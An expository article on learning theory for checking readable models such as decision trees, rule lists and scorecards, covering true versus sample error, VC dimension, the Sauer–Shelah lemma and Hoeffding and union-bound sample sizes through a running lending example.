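# Checking human-readable models against their training distribution: what learning theory permits, and where it fails for deep networks

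## What it means to check a readable model

A readable model is a machine-learning model simple enough for a person to follow from input to prediction. The usual kinds are short decision trees, rule lists, point scores and brief logical formulas. Doctors use them to screen patients, banks use them to score borrowers, and researchers have proposed them for courts in place of proprietary software. In statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with what can be learned from a sample about its source, checking a model is separate from reading it, and "checking" can mean several different tasks.

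### Records, rules and errors

Suppose a lender holds 10,000 records of past loans. Each record contains the answers to the same 20 yes/no questions about the borrower (the features) and whether the borrower defaulted (the label). A learning program turns these records into a decision tree with at most 8 leaves. The tree starts with one question, and each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tree contains at most 7 questions, so it fits on an index card.

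*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains the standard setting through a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn from colour and softness which papayas taste good. The examples come independently from one unknown source, the training distribution. A hypothesis is one rule that labels every possible input, as the lender's tree does. The hypothesis class is the set of all rules the learner can choose from, which in the lender's case is every tree with at most 8 leaves over the 20 features. The learner has to fix this class before seeing the data.

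Two error rates matter. The true error of a hypothesis h is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example (x, y) from the training distribution D:

L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y].

Nobody can compute this number directly, because D is unknown. The sample error, which can be computed, is the share of a given set of examples that h mislabels. If the lender's tree mislabels 800 of the 10,000 records, its sample error is 8%.

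For a rule that someone wrote down before looking at the records, the sample error equals the true error on average over possible samples. This no longer holds once the records have influenced the choice of rule. In the textbook's extreme example, points fall uniformly in a square, and the correct label is 1 inside a smaller square that covers half the area and 0 elsewhere. A rule that memorises the label of every point in the sample, and answers 0 everywhere else, has a sample error of zero but a true error of 1/2. The lender could do the same with a lookup table of 10,000 borrowers. An 8-leaf tree has much less capacity to memorise labels, because it sorts all borrowers into at most eight groups and gives each group one label. VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way, measures this capacity.

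The guarantee a check can give also depends on what one assumes about the class. The realizable case assumes that some hypothesis in the class has a true error of zero. This is a strong assumption for lending data, because two borrowers may give the same 20 answers and one repays while the other defaults. No rule based on those answers gets both right. The agnostic case drops the assumption and gives a weaker guarantee. With high probability over the sample, the learner should find a hypothesis whose true error is at most ε above the lowest in the class, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. If the best 8-leaf tree errs on 30% of borrowers, a tree that errs on 31% meets this standard when ε is at least one percentage point, but its error may still be too high for the lender.

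### Classes that a person can read

A halfspace labels an input by whether a weighted sum of its features passes a threshold. If it has few weights, all small whole numbers, it is a scoring system that people can use by adding, subtracting and multiplying a few numbers. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) describes one built with a hospital sleep laboratory to screen for sleep apnea. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) gives one for loans that assigns 5 points if total interest received is high, 5 if total payment is low, 2 for each of two further conditions and 1 for each of three more. A score of 11 or more out of 17 predicts default.

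A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first condition that holds decides the label. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives a three-rule list for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no for everyone else. Every rule list is also a decision tree, and every tree can be rewritten as a rule list, although the list may be longer.

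Short formulas join yes/no features with "and", "or" and "not". A common kind has three terms linked by "or", and each term joins conditions with "and".

To be readable, all of these classes need a cap on the number of leaves, rules, weights or terms, as well as a transparent form. For example, Lumadjeng and colleagues started from an equation for loan default that multiplies together powers of 42 features. Hardly anyone could use that equation, even though every part of it is visible.

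### Interpretability as a restriction on the class

Where to set the cap depends on people, and no agreed definition of interpretability settles it. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) model the demand for interpretability without defining interpretability itself. They start with a large class H and assume that someone can tell whether each member is interpretable. The interpretable members form a subset H_I, from which the learner must choose. For decision trees, H_I might be all trees under a certain size. For neural networks, it might be those with no hidden layer, which are linear rules.

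The members of H are representations, such as a written-out tree or a table of weights, and two representations may compute the same function. For example, take a formula over 20 features that has three terms joined by "or". The rules of logic let us rewrite it as one long "and" of statements of the form "u or v or w", where each letter stands for a feature or its negation. Each letter has 40 possible values, so there are 64,000 possible statements. Both versions give every input the same label and so have the same true error, but only the short one is useful to a reader.

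Because H_I is a subset of H, the best hypothesis in H_I cannot have a lower true error than the best in H, whatever the judge counts as interpretable. The lowest true error in a class is its approximation error, and MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension* course notes explain that more data does not change it for a fixed class. The learner usually finds a hypothesis with a somewhat higher true error, and the difference is the estimation error, which is often smaller for a smaller class. Suppose the best readable tree errs on 6% of borrowers and the learned tree on 7%, while the best model in a larger class errs on 4% and the learned model on 9%. The learned tree is more accurate here, though the larger class might do better with more data. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that requiring readability may reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged or even improve it, depending on the class, the distribution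 and the number of examples.

Because of this generality, each model gets only a yes-or-no verdict, and they acknowledge that readers may disagree. Lumadjeng and colleagues found such disagreement when they showed people four versions of the same classifiers. Respondents from finance and risk preferred a plain if-then sentence in 57% of assessments, while AI and machine-learning researchers preferred the point-based versions in 72%. The percentages are rough because the comparison included only 34 people, but they raise the question of whose H_I a regulator should use.

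The model also leaves out explanations of single predictions. A rejected applicant may want to know which of her answers led to the rejection, but the path through a readable tree can include answers that made no difference. For example, a tree might first split on whether the applicant rents, then test on both branches whether she has missed a payment, and predict default whenever she has. The path for a renter with a missed payment includes both facts, although the missed payment alone determines the prediction. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a proof that tree paths can contain arbitrarily many such redundant features.

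A third limit, particularly important for checking, is that the standard for readability must not depend on the training sample. It may depend on the task, the audience or separate held-out data. The lender who settles on 8 leaves beforehand meets this condition. If she sees a poor fit, allows 12 leaves and then reports the result as though she had planned on 12, she has in effect searched a larger class than the one she names, and guarantees for the named class no longer apply.

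*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) gives another formal account, in which interpretability is a property of the target concept. A concept is interpretable by a class of simple rules if a shallow combination of those rules approximates it well. The lender already has a tree, so the restriction to a subset is more convenient for her.

### What reading shows

A lender who reads her decision tree can see exactly what the rule is. She can trace any applicant to a leaf, see which features the tree ignores, and notice a question that the law forbids her to ask. But she can't tell from the tree alone whether the rule is true of borrowers, because that depends on the training distribution.

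The loan study by Lumadjeng and colleagues illustrates the gap. They cut the 42-feature equation down to seven features and derived a scorecard from the same seven. Readers understood both, and across all the versions, between 92% and 100% of responses correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. On a measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers, where random ranking would score about 0.10, the seven-feature equation scored 0.885 and the scorecard 0.329. Readers could not detect this difference from the scorecard's wording. A simplified version of a model is therefore a new hypothesis, and someone has to measure its errors separately.

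Seeing a model's formula may even make people worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its output, while the predictions stayed the same. People who saw a formula with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict. But when the model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, people who could see that faulty coefficient corrected the price less than those who could not. The difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that seeing the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. The participants were laypeople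 recruited online, and a professional auditor might do better.

A sensible-looking tree is also unlikely to be the only sensible one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) studies the set of all trees that do nearly as well as the best on a given dataset. With only ten features and four levels of questions, that set may contain more than 10^12 trees. They can differ widely in structure, and a reader who saw just one might find a plausible explanation for it. That explanation may not be causal either. Angelino and colleagues warn that their rule lists only predict and should not guide policy.

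### Four questions

If someone asks the lender whether she has checked her tree, the question could mean any of these:

1. How often does this tree err on the training distribution?
2. Does any tree in the class fit that distribution?
3. Is this tree close to the best in the class?
4. Is the tree right where the distribution puts little or no weight?

The error rate is the simplest to find. The lender takes labelled records that played no part in building the tree and counts the tree's mistakes on them. She does not need to read the tree for this, so the same method works for a model that nobody can read, such as a deep network.

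One can ask whether any tree in the class fits before training one. In *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about halfspaces. The theory guarantees a good result if the unknown rule is a halfspace, so they ask how one can know that it is. A tester answers this from examples, without having to produce a model. With high probability, it must accept if some halfspace matches the labels perfectly and reject if every halfspace disagrees with them on more than a share ε of the distribution. Between these two cases, either answer is acceptable.

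A buyer can measure a model's error rate without learning how close the model is to the best one in its class. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) describes a seller who offers a trained model and invites the buyer to try it out. Suppose the buyer does, and the model labels 80% of fresh examples correctly. Another model in the same class might still have reached 95%, since the seller may have stopped training early or used poor data. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) ask what it takes to verify a model's quality with help from a trainer the buyer does not trust.

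A tree can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose all combinations of the 20 answers are equally likely and the label is whether the number of yeses is even. Every leaf of an 8-leaf tree is reached without using at least 13 of the answers, so exactly half of the combinations that reach it have an even count. Every tree in the class is therefore wrong half the time, and the lender's tree is as good as the best of them but no better than guessing.

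A model's accuracy on cases that are rare in the distribution barely affects its true error. Twenty yes/no questions allow 1,048,576 combinations of answers, and 10,000 records can cover fewer than 1% of them. If one combination occurs once in a million borrowers, a wrong label there adds one millionth to the true error, and the lender will most likely never see the case in her data. A wrong label on a combination with probability zero adds nothing, but such cases can still matter. The lender's records contain only people to whom she granted a loan, since nobody else had the chance to repay or default. If she now uses the tree to decide on the kind of applicant she used to turn away, a low error on past loans is no evidence that the tree is accurate for them, and collecting more records from the same source will not help.

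## Measuring how much a class of models can fit

Unlike an 8-leaf tree, a lookup table can memorise the labels of 10,000 borrowers. Learning theorists measure this difference by asking which labels a class of models could match, regardless of the true ones. If the class could match every possible labelling of some group of borrowers, a perfect fit to that group is no evidence that the model will work on anyone else.

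### Shattering

If each of m inputs can take one of two labels, there are 2^m ways to label the set. A class shatters the set if it contains, for every one of these labellings, a hypothesis that produces it. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. VC stands for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced the idea in 1971.

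A very small class contains the rules "predict default if the loan is larger than t", one for each number t. It shatters any single loan, because t can be above or below the loan's size. For two loans of different sizes, no t gives "default" for the smaller and "repays" for the larger, so the class cannot shatter them and its VC dimension is 1.

Now suppose the lender plots borrowers by income and debt and separates predicted defaulters from the rest with a straight line. *Support vector machines and Radon's theorem* (Adams, Farnell and Story, 2020) uses lines in the plane as its example. Three borrowers who do not lie on one line can be labelled in eight ways. Two of these labellings give everyone the same label, and a line with all three borrowers on one side produces them. In the other six, one borrower differs from the other two, and a line can separate that borrower from the others.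 Lines can therefore produce all eight labellings, which means they shatter the three points.

Lines in the plane never shatter four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line separates it from them. Otherwise the points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, and no line separates the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that when the corners of a square are labeled by diagonal in this way, any line gets at least one of the four labels wrong, an error of at least 1/4 if the corners are equally likely. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is exactly 3.

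One well-chosen set of three points is enough to prove that the dimension is at least 3, even though a line cannot separate the middle of three points in a row from both its neighbours. Proving that the dimension is at most 3 takes more work, because it requires ruling out every set of four points.

### Halfspaces with many features

For halfspaces over n features the VC dimension is n + 1. The lender's 20 yes/no answers, coded as 1 and 0, show why it is at least that. Consider the borrower who answers no to everything and the 20 borrowers who each answer yes to exactly one question. Choose any labels for these 21 people, writing +1 for default and −1 for repayment, with y₀ for the first borrower and yᵢ for the one who says yes to question i. Set

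b = y₀/2 and wᵢ = yᵢ − b.

A borrower's score is b plus the weights of her yes answers, and the rule predicts default if the score is positive. The first borrower scores y₀/2, and borrower i scores b + wᵢ = yᵢ. Every score has the right sign, so halfspaces shatter the 21 points.

The proof that they cannot shatter n + 2 points uses a theorem of Johann Radon. Given points x₁, …, xₙ₊₂, look for numbers a₁, …, aₙ₊₂, not all zero, such that

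Σ aᵢ = 0 and Σ aᵢxᵢ = 0.

These are n + 1 linear equations in n + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. The points with positive aᵢ form group P, and the rest form group N. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by the sum of the positive aᵢ gives a point z that is a weighted average of the points in P and also of the points in N. For the corners of a square, z is the centre, where the diagonals meet.

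Suppose a halfspace labels every point in P as +1 and every point in N as −1. Because its score is linear, the score of z is a weighted average of the scores in P, which are positive, and also of the scores in N, which are not. The score of z would then be both positive and not positive, so no halfspace can produce this labelling of the n + 2 points.

A scorecard over the lender's 20 answers is a halfspace with restricted weights, so the class of such scorecards has a VC dimension of at most 21, whatever point values the designer allows.

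### Samples larger than the VC dimension

A finite sample cannot distinguish two hypotheses that give it the same labels, so it divides even an infinite class, such as the halfspaces, into finitely many groups, one for each labelling. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, builds its treatment of infinite classes on this observation. The learner uses the data to choose a group, but any choice within that group is not based on the data, so the number of groups matters rather than the number of hypotheses. The growth function τ(m) is the largest number of different labellings that the class produces on any m points.

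If the VC dimension is d, then τ(m) = 2^m for every m up to d. Past d, some labelling is always missing. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published independently in 1972, shows that the class then misses almost all of them as m grows. With C(m, i) for the number of ways to choose i points out of m, it states that

τ(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

For m ≥ d the right-hand side is at most (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) quotes the lemma in this form. For a fixed d, the count grows like a power of m, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each new point.

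Lines in the plane have d = 3. They can produce at most 15 of the 16 possible labellings of 4 points, at most 176 of the 1,024 labellings of 10 points, and at most 166,751 of the roughly 1.3 × 10^30 labellings of 100 points. If someone labelled 100 borrowers by tossing a fair coin for each, the chance that some line would fit all the labels would be below 2 in 10^25. The lender's halfspaces have d = 21, so the lemma limits them to fewer than 2^218 of the 2^10,000 possible labellings of 10,000 records.

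The lemma has a short proof that counts shattered sets. It first shows that any collection of labellings of m points shatters at least as many subsets of those points as it has members, counting the empty set. A single labelling shatters the empty set, so the claim holds for one labelling. If there are two or more, some of them disagree on a point x, and the label of x splits the collection into two halves. By induction, each half shatters at least as many subsets as it has members. None of these subsets contains x, because x has only one label within each half. If both halves shatter the same subset A, the whole collection shatters both A and A with x added, so the two counts of A correspond to two different shattered subsets. The whole collection therefore shatters at least as many subsets as it has members. In a class of VC dimension d, every shattered subset has at most d points. The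 sum in the lemma is the number of subsets with at most d points, so the class can produce at most that many labellings of the m points.

### The capacity of readable classes

A class needs at least 2^d different hypotheses to shatter d points, so the VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) states this bound and the extreme case, the class of all yes/no functions of n yes/no features, which has a VC dimension of 2^n. For the lender's unrestricted lookup table, that is 2^20, or 1,048,576.

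Her trees are easy to count. A tree with 8 leaves has 7 questions, and there are 429 ways to arrange them. Each question can use any of the 20 features, which gives 20^7 choices, and each leaf can carry either label, which gives 2^8. The product is

429 × 20^7 × 2^8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^14.

A smaller tree is equivalent to an 8-leaf tree in which some questions make no difference, so this total covers every tree in the class. Many trees compute the same function, so there are fewer distinct rules than trees. The total is just under 2^47, so it takes 47 bits to specify the lender's tree, and her class cannot shatter 47 points. Its VC dimension is therefore at most 46.

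A lower bound for 8-leaf trees follows from a result about trees that test only one feature. *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2022) cites a 2015 result by Yıldız that the VC dimension of these one-feature trees, given n yes/no features to choose from, is log₂(n + 1), rounded down, plus 1. With 20 features this is 5. Five points have 32 labellings, of which two are constant and the other 30 form 15 pairs of opposites. One feature can produce both labellings in a pair, depending on which leaf predicts default, so 15 suitable features are enough. Six points would need 31. With 8 leaves, the lender can use two features to sort borrowers into four groups, which takes three tests, and then run one more test in each group, choosing any of the other 18 features for each. Each group contributes five points, so 8-leaf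 trees shatter a set of 20. Their VC dimension lies between 20 and 46.

Those 20 points have to be well chosen, but smaller sets need not be. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) proves that trees with k leaves shatter every set of k distinct points. The tree splits the set using a question on which two of the points differ, then splits each part the same way until every point has its own leaf. So for any eight borrowers, no two of whom gave identical answers, some 8-leaf tree fits their repayment records perfectly, whichever of them repaid.

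For trees with k questions over n yes/no features, the same paper shows that the VC dimension is at least proportional to k and at most proportional to k log n. The upper limit comes from counting the possible trees. There are at most 4^k arrangements, n^k choices of features and 2^(k+1) sets of leaf labels, so the base-2 logarithm of the number of trees is at most k log₂ n + 3k + 1. This bound grows linearly with the number of questions but only logarithmically with the number of features. If the lender had 400 features, the bound for her 7-question trees would increase by only about 30 bits.

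Numeric features such as income make the class infinite, since a question can use any threshold. But for m borrowers, each feature has at most m − 1 thresholds that split them in different ways. The 8-leaf trees over 20 numeric features therefore produce at most 429 × (20m)^7 × 2^8 labellings. This is less than 2^m once m reaches 93, so the VC dimension is at most 92. For a tree of fixed shape with L leaves and ℓ numeric features, Leboeuf and colleagues prove an upper bound of order L log(Lℓ). They also find the exact VC dimension of one-question trees, which is 7 for 20 numeric features. General formulas with explicit constants can be much looser. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives a bound of 10 × 2^h × (h + log₂ ℓ) for trees of height h, which limits the VC dimension to 585 for three levels of questions and 20 numeric features.

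Loose bounds can still be useful for comparing trees. Leboeuf and colleagues used their bounds to decide which branches to cut from overgrown trees, and on 25 datasets this worked better than two standard pruning methods. The experiment supports using VC dimension to rank trees by how much they are likely to overfit, but it doesn't show that the bounds are close to the true values.

Rule lists have a cap on the number of rules, k, and on the number of conditions in each rule, z. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, prove that over d yes/no features the VC dimension is at most

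kz log₂(2ed/z) + 2.

Lists like the one for reoffending, with three rules of up to two conditions each, would have a VC dimension of at most 36 over the lender's 20 features. Counting the lists directly lowers this bound to 27. When each rule has one condition, there is also a proven lower bound of k log₂((d + k)/k), where k is the number of rules and d is the number of features. Lists of three such rules therefore have a VC dimension between 8 and 17.

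The cap on length makes the bound much smaller. Earlier work had shown that lists of any length, built from a fixed pool of rules, have a VC dimension equal to the size of the pool, which is 210 for rules with up to two conditions on 20 features. Pellegrina and Vandin use their smaller bound to train on a random sample of a large dataset, and the sample size they need does not grow with the dataset.

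*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) considers marketing rules short enough to say aloud, such as sending a promotion to a customer who has not bought anything for thirty days and lives in Chicago. Each rule is one sentence, made of clauses joined by "and", "or" or "either … or". Any such sentence can be turned into a decision tree. Adding "and D" attaches the question D to every leaf that predicts yes, and adding "or D" attaches it to every leaf that predicts no. A three-clause sentence therefore becomes a three-level tree, so the class of three-clause sentences cannot have a higher VC dimension than the class of three-level trees. The reverse conversion can fail, because even a two-level tree may ask three different questions.

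Zhang's application has 450 possible clauses. Trees with three full levels of questions about these clauses have a VC dimension of at most 69, by the same count as before. Zhang puts the number of three-clause sentences at 6.5 × 10^9, so their VC dimension is at most 32.

The application also illustrates low capacity in practice. It uses data on 176,961 households from a trial in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount at random. On the training records, a neural network's choice of whom to mail earned an estimated $3.84 per customer, and the best three-clause sentence earned $2.76. On fresh records, the network fell to $3.03, while the sentence was nearly unchanged at $2.80. Most of the network's apparent advantage had therefore come from fitting the training records, and the remaining 23-cent gap is smaller than the standard error of either estimate.

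### A one-number formula with infinite capacity

Zhang suggests treating comprehensibility as the inverse of model complexity, with VC dimension as one possible measure of complexity. This is a reasonable approximation for the capped classes above, but it fails for the class of rules that predict 1 when sin(ωx) is positive and 0 otherwise. Anyone who remembers school trigonometry can read these rules, which each have one feature, x, and one adjustable number, ω, but the class has infinite VC dimension.

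To see why, take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with desired labels 1, 0 and 1, and choose ω = 101π. At the first point the sine is sin(10.1π), which equals sin(0.1π) and is positive. At the second it is sin(1.01π), which is negative, and at the third it is sin(0.101π), which is positive. In general, ω is π times a whole number that ends in 1. Reading leftwards from that final digit, the next digits correspond to the points in order, with 0 for each point labelled 1 and 1 for each point labelled 0. This works for any number of points in the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

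The formula is a lookup table whose entries are the digits of ω. A reader sees one parameter and may not check how many digits it has. If a computer stores ω in 32 bits, the class has at most 2^32 members, so its VC dimension is at most 32. For a readable model with numerical weights, the cap should therefore limit the digits in each weight as well as the number of weights. Scoring systems with small whole-number points already meet this condition.

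A model drawn as a picture can also have more capacity than it appears to. Suppose the lender draws a convex outline on her plot of income and debt and rejects everyone inside it. If the borrowers lie on a circle, she can pick out any group of them by joining its members with straight lines, since everyone else on the circle stays outside. This works for any number of borrowers, so convex outlines have infinite VC dimension unless she limits the number of corners.

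The converse also fails: a class of low capacity can be completely unreadable. If a company fixes 1,024 enormous neural networks before seeing the data and lets the data choose among them, the VC dimension of its class is at most 10. That is no more than half the lender's lower bound of 20, though nobody can follow a single one of the networks. (The class of all settings of a network's weights is another matter, and its VC dimension is usually very large.)

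### VC dimension as a measure of simplicity

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that the sine rules are not a counterexample to the idea that VC dimension measures simplicity, although they look like one. He starts from the difficulty of saying how simple a single hypothesis is. The obvious measure is the length of its shortest description, but that depends on the language. For any rule that is short in one language, someone can design another language in which it is long. The number of parameters also depends on how one writes the rules.

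VC dimension depends only on which labellings the hypotheses produce, not on the notation, so rewriting every three-term "or" formula as a long "and" formula leaves it unchanged. By this measure the class of sine rules is extremely complex, because it can fit any labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, however many there are. Sterkenburg connects this with Karl Popper's idea that a simple theory is one that evidence could easily refute. Almost any random labelling of 100 borrowers would refute the lender's trees, but no labelling of those points could refute the sine class. He concludes that VC dimension is a plausible and robust measure of a class's simplicity, but does not claim that it is the only one.

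The argument seems right for classes, though he acknowledges that the choice of language matters again when someone redescribes the inputs. If the lender adds a feature for each of the 190 pairs of answers, recording whether the two agree, she can still say that she uses 8-leaf trees, but the phrase now refers to a larger class.

A more serious limit is that the measure applies only to classes of models, not to individual models. The lender's tree belongs both to the class of 8-leaf trees, whose VC dimension is at most 46, and to the class of all functions of her 20 features, whose VC dimension is 1,048,576. Which number is relevant depends on what other models she would have been willing to choose, and that isn't printed on the index card. Sterkenburg quotes Judea Pearl, who noted in 1978 that guarantees of this kind would be the same for any class with the same number of members. Short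 models get good guarantees because there are few of them, and a reader can't tell how large the class was from finding one model simple.

VC dimension also ignores the training distribution. It is the size of the largest set of possible inputs that the class can shatter, even if the distribution never produces that set. The proof for halfspaces used 21 borrowers who each answer yes at most once, and perhaps no such people apply for loans. The class may be less flexible on the borrowers who do apply than its VC dimension suggests. A low VC dimension also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as in the example of the 8-leaf trees when the label depended on whether the number of yeses was even. Nor does it guarantee that mistakes are easy to find. The class of rules that predict "repays" for everyone except one type of borrower has a VC dimension of only 1, yet a mistake about that one type can be hard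 to find.

For halfspaces, the ordinary definition does not account for the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Suppose all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin and a labelling counts only if some halfspace produces it with a margin of at least γ. *The VC dimension of partial concept classes via Radon's theorem* (2026) proves, in a more general setting, that the number of points such rules can shatter then has a limit that does not depend on the number of features. In ordinary space, one can prove this by grouping an even number m of shattered points into pairs and giving the two members of each pair opposite labels. If a halfspace achieves margin γ on this labelling, the sum of the +1 points minus the sum of the −1 points is a vector of length at least mγ, because each point contributes at least γ in the direction of the weights and the threshold cancels.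 But each pair contributes a difference of length at most 2, so if the +1 in each pair is assigned at random, the squared length of the vector averages at most 4 × m/2 = 2m. Some assignment must therefore give a squared length of at most 2m, so m²γ² ≤ 2m, and m is at most 2/γ².

With a margin of 0.1, this limits the class to about 200 points, even if the inputs have a million features, which give unrestricted halfspaces a VC dimension of 1,000,001. The limit doesn't help the lender at that margin, because her 20 features already limit her class to 21 points.

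## Working out how many labelled examples the check needs

A few thousand labelled records are enough for the lender to estimate any model's true error from its sample error, as long as she didn't use those records to choose the model. If she used them to choose her tree, the number she needs grows with the capacity of the class she chose it from.

### A finished model on fresh records

Suppose the lender finishes her tree and then collects n new records from the same source. If the tree's true error is p, each new record works like a toss of a coin that lands on "mistake" with probability p. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the share of mistakes can stray from p:

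P(|sample error − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To prove the bound, let Zᵢ be 1 if the tree gets record i wrong and 0 otherwise. For any λ > 0, the sample error falls below the true error p by at least ε exactly when e^(λΣ(p − Zᵢ)) is at least e^(λnε). The probability that a positive random quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level. Because the records are independent, the average of e^(λΣ(p − Zᵢ)) is a product of n factors, each at most e^(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε), which equals e^(−2nε²) when λ = 4ε. The same argument gives the same bound for a sample error that is too high, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front.

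Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted chance of a misleading sample, gives the margin

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and 10,000 records give a margin of 1.4 percentage points. If the tree mislabels 8% of the new records, the lender can report a true error between 6.6% and 9.4%. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) stresses that the sample error is random. The tree's true error is fixed, and the 5% is the chance of drawing records whose error rate differs from it by more than the margin.

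The formula does not include the number of leaves or the model class, so the same 10,000 records would give the same margin for a neural network with a billion weights. Halving the margin takes four times as many records.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends computing exact binomial probabilities instead of using the approximation. If a rule for predicting rain is wrong on 38 of 100 days, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error between 26% and 50% at 90% confidence, while the exact calculation puts it between 30% and 47%. For the lender's 8% on 10,000 records, the exact margin is only about half a percentage point. Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the average plus or minus two standard deviations. If the sample contains no mistakes, that interval has zero width, which would mean that a finite number of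 records had established the true error with certainty.

A simpler argument applies when the tree makes no mistakes. A tree with a true error above ε labels all n records correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives ε = ln(1/δ)/n. A tree that makes no mistakes on 10,000 fresh records therefore has a true error of at most 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

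### A model chosen on the same records

The lender cannot train on the records she keeps for testing. Langford points out that for some learning problems, training on the held-out records as well would have cut the true error from 50% to zero. She may therefore want to train the tree on all 10,000 records and trust its error on them.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that the tree stays the same whichever records she happens to draw. A search for the lowest sample error favours trees that got lucky on these particular records. But before the draw, every tree in the class is a fixed tree, so the inequality holds for each of them separately. The union bound then combines them: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a class of M models,

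P(some model's sample error is off by at least ε) ≤ 2M e^(−2nε²),

and the margin becomes

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n).

The lender's class has about 1.4 × 10^14 trees, by the earlier count. With 10,000 records, the margin is 4.3 points for whichever tree her program returns. That is about three times the margin for a single tree fixed in advance, because the margin depends on the number of trees, M, only through its logarithm.

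A class has uniform convergence if it has this property for every tolerance ε, given enough records. The sample error is then close to the true error for all its models at once, and the same sample size works for every distribution. MIT's course notes show that this also helps determine whether a tree is close to the best in its class. Suppose the lender chooses the tree with the lowest sample error. That tree may look up to 4.3 points better than it is, and the tree with the lowest true error may look up to 4.3 points worse, so the chosen tree's true error is at most 8.5 points above the best. She can tighten this bound to 5.6 points, because the best tree does not depend on her records and its own margin is therefore only 1.4 points.

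For the lookup table, M is 2^1,048,576 and the margin exceeds 600 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous.

If a tree makes no mistakes on its own training records, the union bound multiplies the earlier probability by M, and the upper limit on the tree's true error becomes ln(M/δ)/n, or 0.36%. A tree will rarely fit real loan records without mistakes.

| Check at 95% confidence | Margin with 10,000 records | Highest true error if there are no mistakes | Records for a 1-point margin |
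|---|---|---|---|
| Any finished model, fresh records | 1.4 points | 0.03% | 18,400 |
| 8-leaf tree, its own training records | 4.3 points | 0.36% | 181,000 |
| Lookup table, its own training records | vacuous | vacuous | 3.6 billion |

Checking the tree on about 1,020 fresh records gives the same 4.3-point margin as checking it on all 10,000 training records. Unless training on the last tenth of her data would improve the tree a great deal, the lender is better off holding that tenth back for the check.

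Langford shows that no one can improve the union bound much without further information. He constructs a problem in which each model reads a single feature and the models make their mistakes independently, and some model misleads almost as often as the bound permits. The bound can be wasteful when models mislead on the same samples, as many of the 140 trillion trees would because they are nearly identical. If all the models in a class made identical predictions, the fresh-data margin would be the right one. The observed error rate is also useful information. Inequalities that use it, such as those in *Machine Learning*, lower the upper limit for a tree with 8% training error from about 12% to about 10.5%.

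### Infinite classes

If the lender's features include income, M is infinite. The trees fall into only finitely many groups according to their predictions on her records, but she can't apply the union bound directly to those groups because they depend on the records.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining a second sample of n records, which nobody has to collect. If some tree's true error is at least ε above its error on the real sample, then its error on the imaginary sample will probably be at least ε/2 above it too. So it is enough to limit the chance that the two samples disagree. Pool the 2n records and then decide at random which of them belong to the real sample. The pool does not depend on that decision, and the class produces at most τ(2n) labellings of it, where τ is the growth function. A union bound over those labellings gives the theorem, here in the form that *Machine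 Learning* proves. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class satisfies

true error of h ≤ sample error of h + √(8 ln(2τ(2n)/δ) / n).

For a class of VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that ln τ(2n) is at most d ln(2en/d). This bound grows far more slowly than n, so the margin shrinks to zero as n increases.

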